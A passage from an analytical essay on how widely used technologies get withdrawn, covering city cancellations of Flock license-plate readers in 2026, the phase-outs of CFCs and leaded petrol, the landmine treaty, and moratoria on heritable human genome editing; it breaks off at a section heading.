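By the end of August 2026, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had recorded 214 cities and counties dropping Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Of these, 165 left in 2026, including 90 in August. The total is equivalent to about 4% of Flock's 5,000 customers. By 22 October, the Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing two cities over plate readers, had counted 284 local governments that had cancelled contracts, or a little under 6%. Both percentages are rough, partly because the institute's list covers plate readers in general, not only Flock's.

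Flock's network may have grown while these cities were leaving. A spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. If Flock counts non-renewals as Secure Justice does, it gained about 1,650 customers in eight months, but the company has not published the number.

### How cities got out

San Diego appears to be the largest city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers. Its council approved the Flock contract in 2023. In December 2025, after hundreds of people spoke at a hearing, the council voted five to three to keep the readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). A majority voted again in mid-2026 to continue the contract.

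Support then collapsed within weeks. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councilman who had repeatedly voted for the license plate readers, withdrew his support because residents feared that immigration agents were using them. On 12 November news broke that police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a civilian he was allegedly involved with. Another supporter on the council changed sides the same day. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the readers would make "life easier for criminals", promised not to veto a cancellation. This account comes from a KPBS report that PANA, one of the groups opposing the cameras, reposted as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

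The council voted seven to nil on 16 November, with two members absent. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. That Friday, Flock confirmed it had disconnected its services, and the company that supplied the 500 cameras agreed to remove them for free.

San Diego had done much the same thing before. In 2016 it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, which the city's sustainability department wanted for studying traffic and parking. Police discovered they could use the footage and began doing so in 2018. After protests, the city switched off all 3,000 cameras in 2020, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA. This first withdrawal passed the test of obedience but did poorly on duration, because the council approved the new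 network three years later.

New Bedford, Massachusetts, stopped using its Flock license plate cameras about three months before the city council banned them. The police chief suspended their use in August 2026 after an officer was accused of tracking her former partner with them, according to *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (Barnes, 2026). In October the city gave notice that it would let its contract expire on 12 November, according to *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract* (Bianchi, 2026). The council also passed what *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance* (Bianchi, 2026) called a temporary ban. Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed it and proposed rules for using plate readers instead. On 25 November the council overrode him by eight votes to three, just enough for the two-thirds majority it needed, according to *New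 Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026). By then the ban could only stop the city from signing a new contract.

The city council of Providence, Rhode Island, is trying to remove license plate readers that the city's police still use. On 3 December it gave final approval to a ban on the readers on city property, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). The vote was nine to three, one short of the ten needed to override the veto that Mayor Brett Smiley has promised. Rhode Island's police chiefs support him, arguing that the city's readers help police across the state, according to News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026). A shared network thus gives agencies outside a city a reason to oppose removing it.

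Two states with Republican governors restricted license plate readers in late August. Governor Greg Abbott barred Texas state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune revealed that one agency had spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. Three days later, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had complained that the cameras were creating a "digital AI surveillance state". Neither order bans plate readers statewide, because Texas restricted only state funding and Florida only state highways. But El Paso, several smaller Texas governments and several Florida sheriffs then ended their contracts, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

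### What made it possible to leave

Short contracts made it easier for cities to withdraw. New Bedford's officials only had to let theirs expire, and the Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew theirs. Flock usually leases its cameras for an annual fee, so a departing city writes off little equipment. Collingridge would have called this a low fixed cost. San Diego also requires its council to review surveillance technologies every year. The council president moved the 2026 review from December to November after the scandal broke, so opponents did not need to write a new law or wait for an election.

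Police misuse gave wavering politicians a reason to change sides. FOX6's *Kenosha police ending Flock contract, moving to Axon* reported at least 148 alleged cases nationwide. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged one officer with 100 felonies. Flock's system also made errors, and an audit in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because it had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

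Anger about immigration enforcement was a separate cause, and it grew out of the data sharing that made the network valuable. A City of Berkeley memo (2026) reports that Flock had silently switched on statewide search for 29 of the 30 cameras in Mountain View, California. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. Mountain View's police chief shut the cameras down on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later. In Berkeley, an audit found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies.

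As Flock's network grew, each city's data became available to more people outside the city, a drawback for residents that Arthur's model leaves out. The payoffs that rise as agencies join can also fall as agencies leave. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, points out that every cancellation leaves the remaining agencies with fewer cameras to search. If enough cities leave, others may find the fee harder to justify.

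Withdrawal is sometimes less orderly than it was in San Diego. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police forces have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down.

### How many cities only changed supplier

A city that replaces Flock's license plate readers with another company's has not withdrawn the technology. In February 2026 Denver's mayor dropped Flock and planned a one-year contract with Axon, a rival supplier of police equipment, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026). Kenosha, Wisconsin, is also moving to Axon. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found "a handful" of immediate replacements. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch from their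 existing readers, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Nobody appears to have published a national count of places that switched providers. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their plate readers or moved to another provider, so most of its 284 cases should be real withdrawals. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* covers only Flock and includes suspensions, so it is a poorer measure of whether cities gave up plate readers. Even the institute's list may need correcting later. Santa Cruz, California, voted six to one in January to end its Flock contract but left room for a replacement, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). The Los Angeles police were still negotiating with Flock in September.

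Some cities have stopped using license plate readers altogether. Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its readers in August and said it would not hire another company (Centers, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, 2026). The council in San Jose, California, instead voted unanimously in March to keep the city's cameras under tighter rules (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026).

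These cases suggest that r depends on both the chance that lawmakers decide to withdraw a technology and the chance that their decision then takes effect. For plate readers, a decision to withdraw looks likely to take effect, since San Diego cut off its officers' access in less than a day. Whether lawmakers will make that decision is much less certain. San Diego's council voted twice to keep the readers in the year before it cancelled them, and most of Flock's customers have not held such a vote. If only half of the councils that learn of serious misuse vote to withdraw the cameras, r cannot be above 0.5, however easily they can switch them off.

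City councils also had an easier task than anyone trying to withdraw a technology from a whole economy. Governments agreed to give up chlorofluorocarbons, leaded petrol and landmines after each was already in use in many countries.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so the hypothesis implied serious harm from products in millions of homes.

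Governments first restricted the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbon gases or pump sprays, which often cost less. But CFC production for refrigerators, foam and solvents kept growing, and by the late 1980s this growth had offset most of the reduction from the spray-can bans.

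DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued through the 1970s and early 1980s that the science was too uncertain to justify further limits. It began looking for substitutes after 1974 but largely stopped around 1980, when tighter regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives cost more than CFCs. When lawmakers consider a ban, a substitute may therefore be missing only because companies don't yet expect the ban to come.

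In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits the next year. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The parties tightened it in 1990 and 1992, requiring industrial countries to end production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a fund paid for by richer ones. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which removed much of the advantage of staying out.

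The companies that lost the CFC market were well placed to sell the replacements. These were mainly hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which damage ozone much less, and hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut back hydrofluorocarbons too.

Industrial countries phased out CFCs 22 years after scientists first hypothesized that the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and developing countries did so after 36. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the harm continues long after production ends. Slaper and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that, even under the tightened Montreal Protocol, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe would peak at almost 10% above normal around 2060. Under the original 1987 limits, the rates would have doubled by 2100, so much of the benefit came from the later amendments. The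 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action. The violation was discovered because atmospheric scientists can detect a banned gas from far away, but they have no similar way to detect a police officer asking a colleague in the next town for a search.

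### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who introduced CFCs as refrigerants, had earlier found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

In response to the deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline, and in May 1925 its seller, the Ethyl company, suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 men over a few months, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that wider use might create new dangers and that illnesses that develop slowly might appear later, and it asked the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926. The government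 did not fund those studies, and for the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whom the industry paid.

Leaded petrol weakens the idea that acting early is enough. Sales stopped within three years of the fuel's introduction, when few drivers would have missed it and ethanol was a known alternative that also stops knocking. But the halt lasted only about a year, too short for a study to detect harms that take years to develop. Supporters of early bans could reply that a ban with no end date would have prevented the damage.

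The next serious challenge came in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. Air pollution law then gave regulators a second reason to act. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Ethyl challenged the government's limits on lead in court and lost in 1976.

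Old cars could keep using leaded fuel until their owners scrapped them, so demand shrank every year. Refiners replaced the lead by processing petrol more heavily and blending in other additives. In the 1980s they could also buy and sell permits to use lead, which gave small refineries more time to rebuild. By 1985 few enough cars needed leaded fuel that the government ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol by about 90% within a year, and in 1996 it banned leaded fuel in road vehicles. So governments can reverse entrenchment, at least for products that wear out, by controlling what new buyers get.

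The rest of the world took another 25 years to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. As rich countries stopped buying the lead additive, the remaining manufacturers sold it to poorer ones. In 2010 Innospec, one of these manufacturers, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep up sales. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

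The delay in withdrawing leaded petrol did enormous harm. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as sales of leaded petrol declined, which showed how much of the lead in people's bodies had come from cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. That figure depends on a statistical link between blood lead and test scores, but even a much smaller loss would far outweigh the cost of making petrol without lead.

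### Landmines

Landmines, unlike CFCs and leaded petrol, are designed to do harm. The objection to them is that they injure whoever sets them off, whether soldier or child, and remain dangerous for decades after a war. Governments recognised the problem in 1980, when a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, limited how armies could use landmines. The limits had little effect in the civil wars of the following years in countries such as Cambodia and Angola.

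Six organisations started a campaign for a total ban on anti-personnel mines in 1992. Talks under the existing treaty needed consensus and produced only modest changes in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stored mines.

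The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines after armies all over the world had used them for more than fifty years. Many of those armies could do without the mines, which helped. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reviewed conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that the mines had decided the outcomes. The treaty also still allowed substitutes, including anti-vehicle mines and directional charges that a soldier sets off by hand. The United States refused to sign after it failed to get an exception for the Korean border. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too.

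In the seventeen years between the 1980 protocol and the Ottawa treaty, armies and rebels laid mines that are still killing people. Campaigners in the mid-1990s estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, though this was little more than a guess. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded 5,757 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. The two figures are too different to measure the treaty's effect, but they show that mines remain dangerous long after countries agree to stop using them.

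In 2025 five countries that border Russia announced that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Their governments said that Russia, which had never accepted the ban and was using mines extensively in Ukraine, had made the region more dangerous. Ukraine also tried to suspend its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country withdraw during a war.

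Past dependence on mines does not explain which countries left the treaty. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining, and Latvia only a few thousand, yet all three withdrew within two months of each other. All three had a hostile neighbour that kept the weapon, which is consistent with the third view. But the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals, since Norway also borders Russia and chose in 2025 to stay.

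### What these cases show about r

Widely used technologies can be withdrawn, so r is above zero. Its size depends on how long people are willing to wait, because the three older withdrawals took decades.

| Technology | Early evidence or recognition of harm | Main restriction | State of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production ended by 1996 in industrial countries and 2010 in developing ones |
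| Leaded petrol | 1924 | American limits from the 1970s | Ended for American road vehicles in 1996 and for cars worldwide in 2021 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1980 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Partial, with five countries leaving from 2025 |

Ten years after the date in the second column, all three were still in use. After forty years, CFC production had largely ended, but leaded petrol was near its peak use and mines were still legal in several of the largest military powers. Any value given for r should therefore specify the period it covers. In the ten-period version of the earlier example with r and q, each extra period of use after the harm is known lowers the value of permission by 8. Permission is then worse than a permanent ban if withdrawal takes seven periods, even if withdrawal is certain.

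Strong evidence of harm alone did not lead to a withdrawal in any of these cases. CFC makers had replacements to sell, catalytic converters made leaded fuel useless to new cars, and most of the armies that gave up mines had other ways to defend a position. San Diego's police can go back to ordinary detective work. These cases are a poor guide to withdrawing a future technology that has no such substitute.

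The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol are a poor guide to how often widely used technologies are withdrawn, since people remember and write about them largely because they succeeded. A fair estimate would also have to include technologies that stayed in use. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and more than a billion people still use tobacco. Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, but mines elsewhere still produce more than a million tonnes a year.

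The error can be large. Suppose governments try to withdraw twenty harmful technologies and succeed with five, so r is 0.25. If historians write about four of the successes but only two of the fifteen failures, a reader will see four successes in six cases and put r at about 0.67. The count of Flock cancellations has a similar bias. Secure Justice and the Institute for Justice list the governments that cancelled, but neither list includes the councils that considered the evidence and renewed.

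Whether a withdrawal counts as a success also depends on when someone assesses it. A 2024 list of withdrawn technologies could have included anti-personnel mines in Finland, and a 2021 list could have included San Diego's streetlight cameras. Both entries would now need correcting. Some of the 2026 cancellations may also be reversed, especially in cities that objected to Flock more than to plate readers themselves.

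A few technologies have been withdrawn quickly. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it in November 1961, within two weeks of a doctor's warning that it was causing birth defects. One company could stop the sales, and patients could take something else. Histories of entrenched technologies rarely include such cases, because the technology was withdrawn before it had time to become entrenched. To estimate r properly, researchers would have to list technologies as of the date when good evidence of harm appeared, before anyone knew which would survive, and then follow them all for the same number of years.

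## Heritable genome editing: moratoria before any approved clinical use

No country has approved heritable genome editing, and no hospital depends on it. Doctors who accept a halt on editing embryos give up only something they might have done later, whereas San Diego's police had to give up cameras they used every day. Heritable editing is therefore a good test of whether a halt can last while scientists keep improving the technique.

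### Ten years of appeals

The question became urgent after 2012, when scientists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into an editing tool. A guide molecule leads an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA, where it cuts both strands. The cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported trying this on human embryos that could not have become babies.

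That December, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad public agreement about the proposed use. They supported laboratory research and avoided the word "moratorium".

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December,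 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and found that his team had forged ethics documents.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium in which governments would pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad agreement at home. The heads of the American academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society responded in the same journal without endorsing the moratorium. They pointed to a commission they were setting up to define the standards that clinical use would have to meet. Governments never made the joint pledge. In 2023, a third summit concluded that clinical use was still unacceptable.

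In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year global moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). That was twice as long as the previous call had proposed. The organisations also wanted stronger national laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorised work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. They repeated the call in November 2025, after news that companies were entering the field. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" and asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates.

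### The binding rules

None of these appeals counts as an adopted ban, because scientists cannot make them binding. The legal prohibitions come from governments, and some are older than CRISPR. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, opened for signature in 1997. Its Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but both have their own prohibitions.

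Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published a survey of national policies in *The CRISPR Journal* in 2020. They found relevant documents in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. Eleven countries explicitly permitted laboratory research on edited embryos, while 23 prohibited it. The survey counted guidelines as well as statutes, so some of the 75 may have been unable to punish an offender. China's 2003 guidelines prohibited the kind of experiment He Jiankui carried out but had no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to rely on a law against unlicensed medical practice.

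American law restricts the clinical use of embryo editing indirectly. Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new treatment on people, and federal law stops the agency from accepting applications that involve edited embryos, as the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained in Jewish World Review. Congress first imposed this restriction in December 2015 through a rider, a clause attached to the annual budget. Privately funded laboratory editing remains legal.

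| Measure | Whom it binds | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Countries that ratified it | Depends on national law |
| Summit statement, 2015 | Nobody | Disapproval from other scientists |
| US budget rider, since 2015 | The FDA | A company that goes ahead has no permission for its trial |
| Call in *Nature*, 2019 | Nobody | Disapproval from other scientists |
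| Chinese criminal law, 2021 | Anyone working in China | Up to seven years in prison |
| Call for ten years, 2025 | Nobody | Loss of funding or recognition, if others cooperate |

The rider is the least durable of the binding rules because it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within weeks. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might change the American rules. China tightened its rule after the He Jiankui scandal. His announcement was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and it led to a criminal law against implanting edited embryos before any clinic had an interest in opposing it.

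The record of compliance is good but incomplete. The only publicly known births from edited embryos are the three children from He Jiankui's experiments. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced similar plans in 2019, but the health ministry called them premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. He Jiankui's prison sentence might lead others to keep such births secret.

### More precise editing

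The scientific objection to clinical use was strongest when CRISPR was the only practical tool. Human embryos are bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA, and they can lose large pieces of a chromosome, or a whole one, as a result. Base editing, invented in 2016, avoids that cut. A modified Cas9 finds the target and nicks only one strand, and a second enzyme chemically changes a single letter on the other. In the version that turns A into G, the cell reads the altered A as a G and then corrects the opposite strand to match.

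Chinese researchers had already tested the method in 2017 on embryos that had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have developed normally (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*). In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University posted a much more detailed study of normally fertilised embryos (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*).

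The team changed one letter in PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and in two neighbouring genes that control fetal haemoglobin. They injected the editor either into newly fertilised eggs or into eggs along with the sperm. Some embryos received the editor as finished protein and others as messenger RNA, from which a cell makes the protein. The researchers then separated many of the embryos into single cells and read each cell's DNA. For comparison, they used ordinary CRISPR to cut the same genes in other embryos.

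After injections of the protein, 61% of 77 cells had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. The chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact in all 117 base-edited cells the team checked. Among 23 cells treated with CRISPR, the team found 15 breaks at PCSK9 alone.

The number of errors elsewhere in the genome depended on the guide molecule. With the PCSK9 guide, the team checked 146 likely sites and found unwanted editing at one, in under 1% of the DNA they read. With the haemoglobin guide, they found it at 11 of 14 suspected sites, and in about 37% of the DNA at the worst site. Finding few errors when editing one gene is therefore little evidence that editing another will be as accurate.

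Seven of the nine embryos with enough cells to judge were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all have the same edit. A fertilised egg has usually copied its DNA by the time of injection, so the editor has to change four copies of a gene instead of two and may miss some. None of the 19 embryos injected with the editor as messenger RNA grew beyond the first few cell divisions, while 8 of the 25 injected with it as a protein at the same point reached later stages.

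Mosaicism is a serious problem because clinics can test only a few cells without harming the embryo. If a tenth of an embryo's cells lack the edit, a test of five cells taken at random has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no unedited cells. Real tests are even less informative because embryologists take the cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, rather than from the inner cells that form the fetus.

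The journal *Nature* published the study in September with a less favourable finding about chromosomes. Large deletions occurred after base editing, though far less often than after CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. Egli said that it was "currently not possible" to use the method safely in patients. The study also did not show whether the method could correct a disease mutation, because the team chose its targets for their well-tested guides. The team had too little data to tell whether injecting the editor with the sperm prevents mosaicism. They followed the embryos for about a week, so they could not show whether an edited embryo would become a healthy child.

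### What the companies promise

Several American start-ups want to take the technique further. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, was the first to announce such a company, in August 2025. She called it Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics. It closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). A rival, Bootstrap Bio, had stopped work in late 2025, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group critical of embryo editing. Bootstrap had planned human trials for 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might have avoided American rules.

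Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, promises to stay within those rules. It announced in March 2026 that it would work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and would advance "only when safety thresholds are met". It said it focused solely on research into severe inherited diseases. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

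Critics doubt that Origin will wait for Congress. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use experimental treatments, as a way round the federal restrictions. That route looks difficult because these laws generally cover treatments that have passed a first safety trial, and the rider prevents the FDA from authorising such a trial for edited embryos.

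Preventive, a California company that has raised almost $30 million, makes a more cautious promise. In an announcement quoted in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, its founder, Lucas Harrington, said its mission was to find out whether new editing tools "can be used safely and responsibly" to correct devastating conditions. Executives reportedly said privately that they had found a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said no baby would be born until research had shown the technology to be safe, according to KQED.

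These promises leave each company to decide what counts as safe. They are easy to keep for now, since neither company is known to have a usable method. But investors who have put in $30 million will eventually want a product, and the companies would then become the first businesses to lose money from a continued halt.

### Why the halt has largely held

Bans on heritable genome editing have not made anyone give up an established practice. Fertility clinics can attract patients without offering editing, and researchers can publish embryo studies without starting pregnancies. A clinic that broke the rules would put its existing business at risk. In Britain, for example, clinics need a licence and may implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, with one exception for mitochondrial disease.

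The growth of gene editing that doesn't affect future children has given some institutions an interest in keeping the halt, although entrenchment usually creates opponents of a ban. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine has more than 400 members, many of which develop treatments that edit cells in a patient's body. It warned that rushing into heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing to companies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable uses.

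Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease also have an alternative to editing. They can create embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant one without the mutation. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, about half of the embryos should be free of the Huntington's disease mutation if one parent has a single copy, and about a quarter if both parents do. Screening cannot help couples whose embryos will all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. There are more of them elsewhere, including possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle cell disease.

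These figures may understate the demand, because many patients produce few embryos. In the Huntington's example with one affected parent, a couple with ten embryos has about a 0.1% chance that all of them carry the mutation, but a couple with two has a 25% chance. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks editing could eventually spare such patients repeated rounds of IVF. But the leading methods edit an embryo before anyone can test it, so a doctor would have to inject the healthy embryos too.

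Screening also does little for parents who want unusual traits. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that preventing disease offers almost no reason to edit embryos, and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Scientists doubt that editing could deliver this, since a great many genes affect intelligence. If they are wrong, demand for editing could rise, and the halt would lose the protection that low demand has given it.

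Mitochondrial replacement, a related technique, suggests that stronger demand can lead doctors to get round restrictions and governments to relax them. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg or embryo into one with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy and have a little DNA of their own. Daughters can pass the change on. Screening cannot help some women with faulty mitochondria, so the technique may be their only way to have a healthy child genetically related to them. In 2015 a New York doctor, John Zhang, got round American restrictions by having a patient's embryo implanted in Mexico, and a boy was born the next year. Britain changed its law in 2015 to let a regulator approve the treatment case by case, and doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births by July 2025.

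No hospital depended on mitochondrial replacement either, yet Britain lifted its ban and a doctor evaded the American ban. This comparison favours the third view, that substitutes and demand matter more than timing. But it is only one comparison, and Britain may also have approved mitochondrial replacement because the technique does not let anyone rewrite chosen genes.

Enforcement could become harder even if demand stays low. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worries that a rich person could set up an IVF and genetic testing laboratory for a few million dollars, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮* (2026). Such a laboratory would not have an established clinic's reputation to protect. Regulated clinics can also be fooled. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and investigators found that He Jiankui's team evaded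 this rule by having other people take the blood tests.

### The case for a regulated path

Few mainstream scientists want clinical use now. Those who oppose a moratorium mostly want regulators to define the conditions for the first use, so that anyone who meets them can apply. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the report of the academies' International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing, took this approach. The commission found that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough, then described the steps from laboratory work to a few closely monitored pregnancies. The first uses would be to prevent serious single-gene diseases in the children of couples with few or no alternatives, and doctors would introduce only DNA variants already common in healthy people. Jerabek and colleagues point out that neither edit in Egli's study would qualify.

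One argument for a moratorium is that it can set conditions nobody can meet, which makes it close to a ban whatever its stated length. The 2015 organisers wanted broad public agreement but did not explain how to recognise it. The gene and cell therapy bodies want better governance, a compelling medical need and safety data across generations, yet ISCT also calls heritable editing "ethically indefensible", an objection that no safety data could resolve.

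A second argument is that the American rider prevents useful regulation as well as reckless use. A company that wants to follow the rules cannot have the FDA review a proposed trial, so the agency cannot use such reviews to set the standard of evidence, and the company has a reason to look for a country with weaker rules. But a recognised route to approval could attract investors who would press for an early decision, and the first approval for a rare disease could make wider uses easier to justify.

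Some researchers also fear that a halt will slow the research needed before it can be lifted. One who edits embryos said in Upworthy Science's *He wants to eliminate inherited diseases in embryos* that if countries keep banning and refusing to fund the research, "maybe 100 years will not be enough". This is a fair objection to bans on research, but the 2019 and 2025 calls were to halt clinical use. In the United States, public money is short mainly because a separate rule has, since 1996, barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Egli's study received money from a Czech research institute's technology transfer company and later from its foundation, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

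The two camps will differ in practice only if editing becomes safe. Under the commission's plan, a national regulator could then consider a particular couple's case. Under a moratorium, politicians would first have to lift it, and they might not do so for a dozen families a year. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler still prefers a temporary moratorium because the science is moving so quickly.

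### What researchers have learned without births

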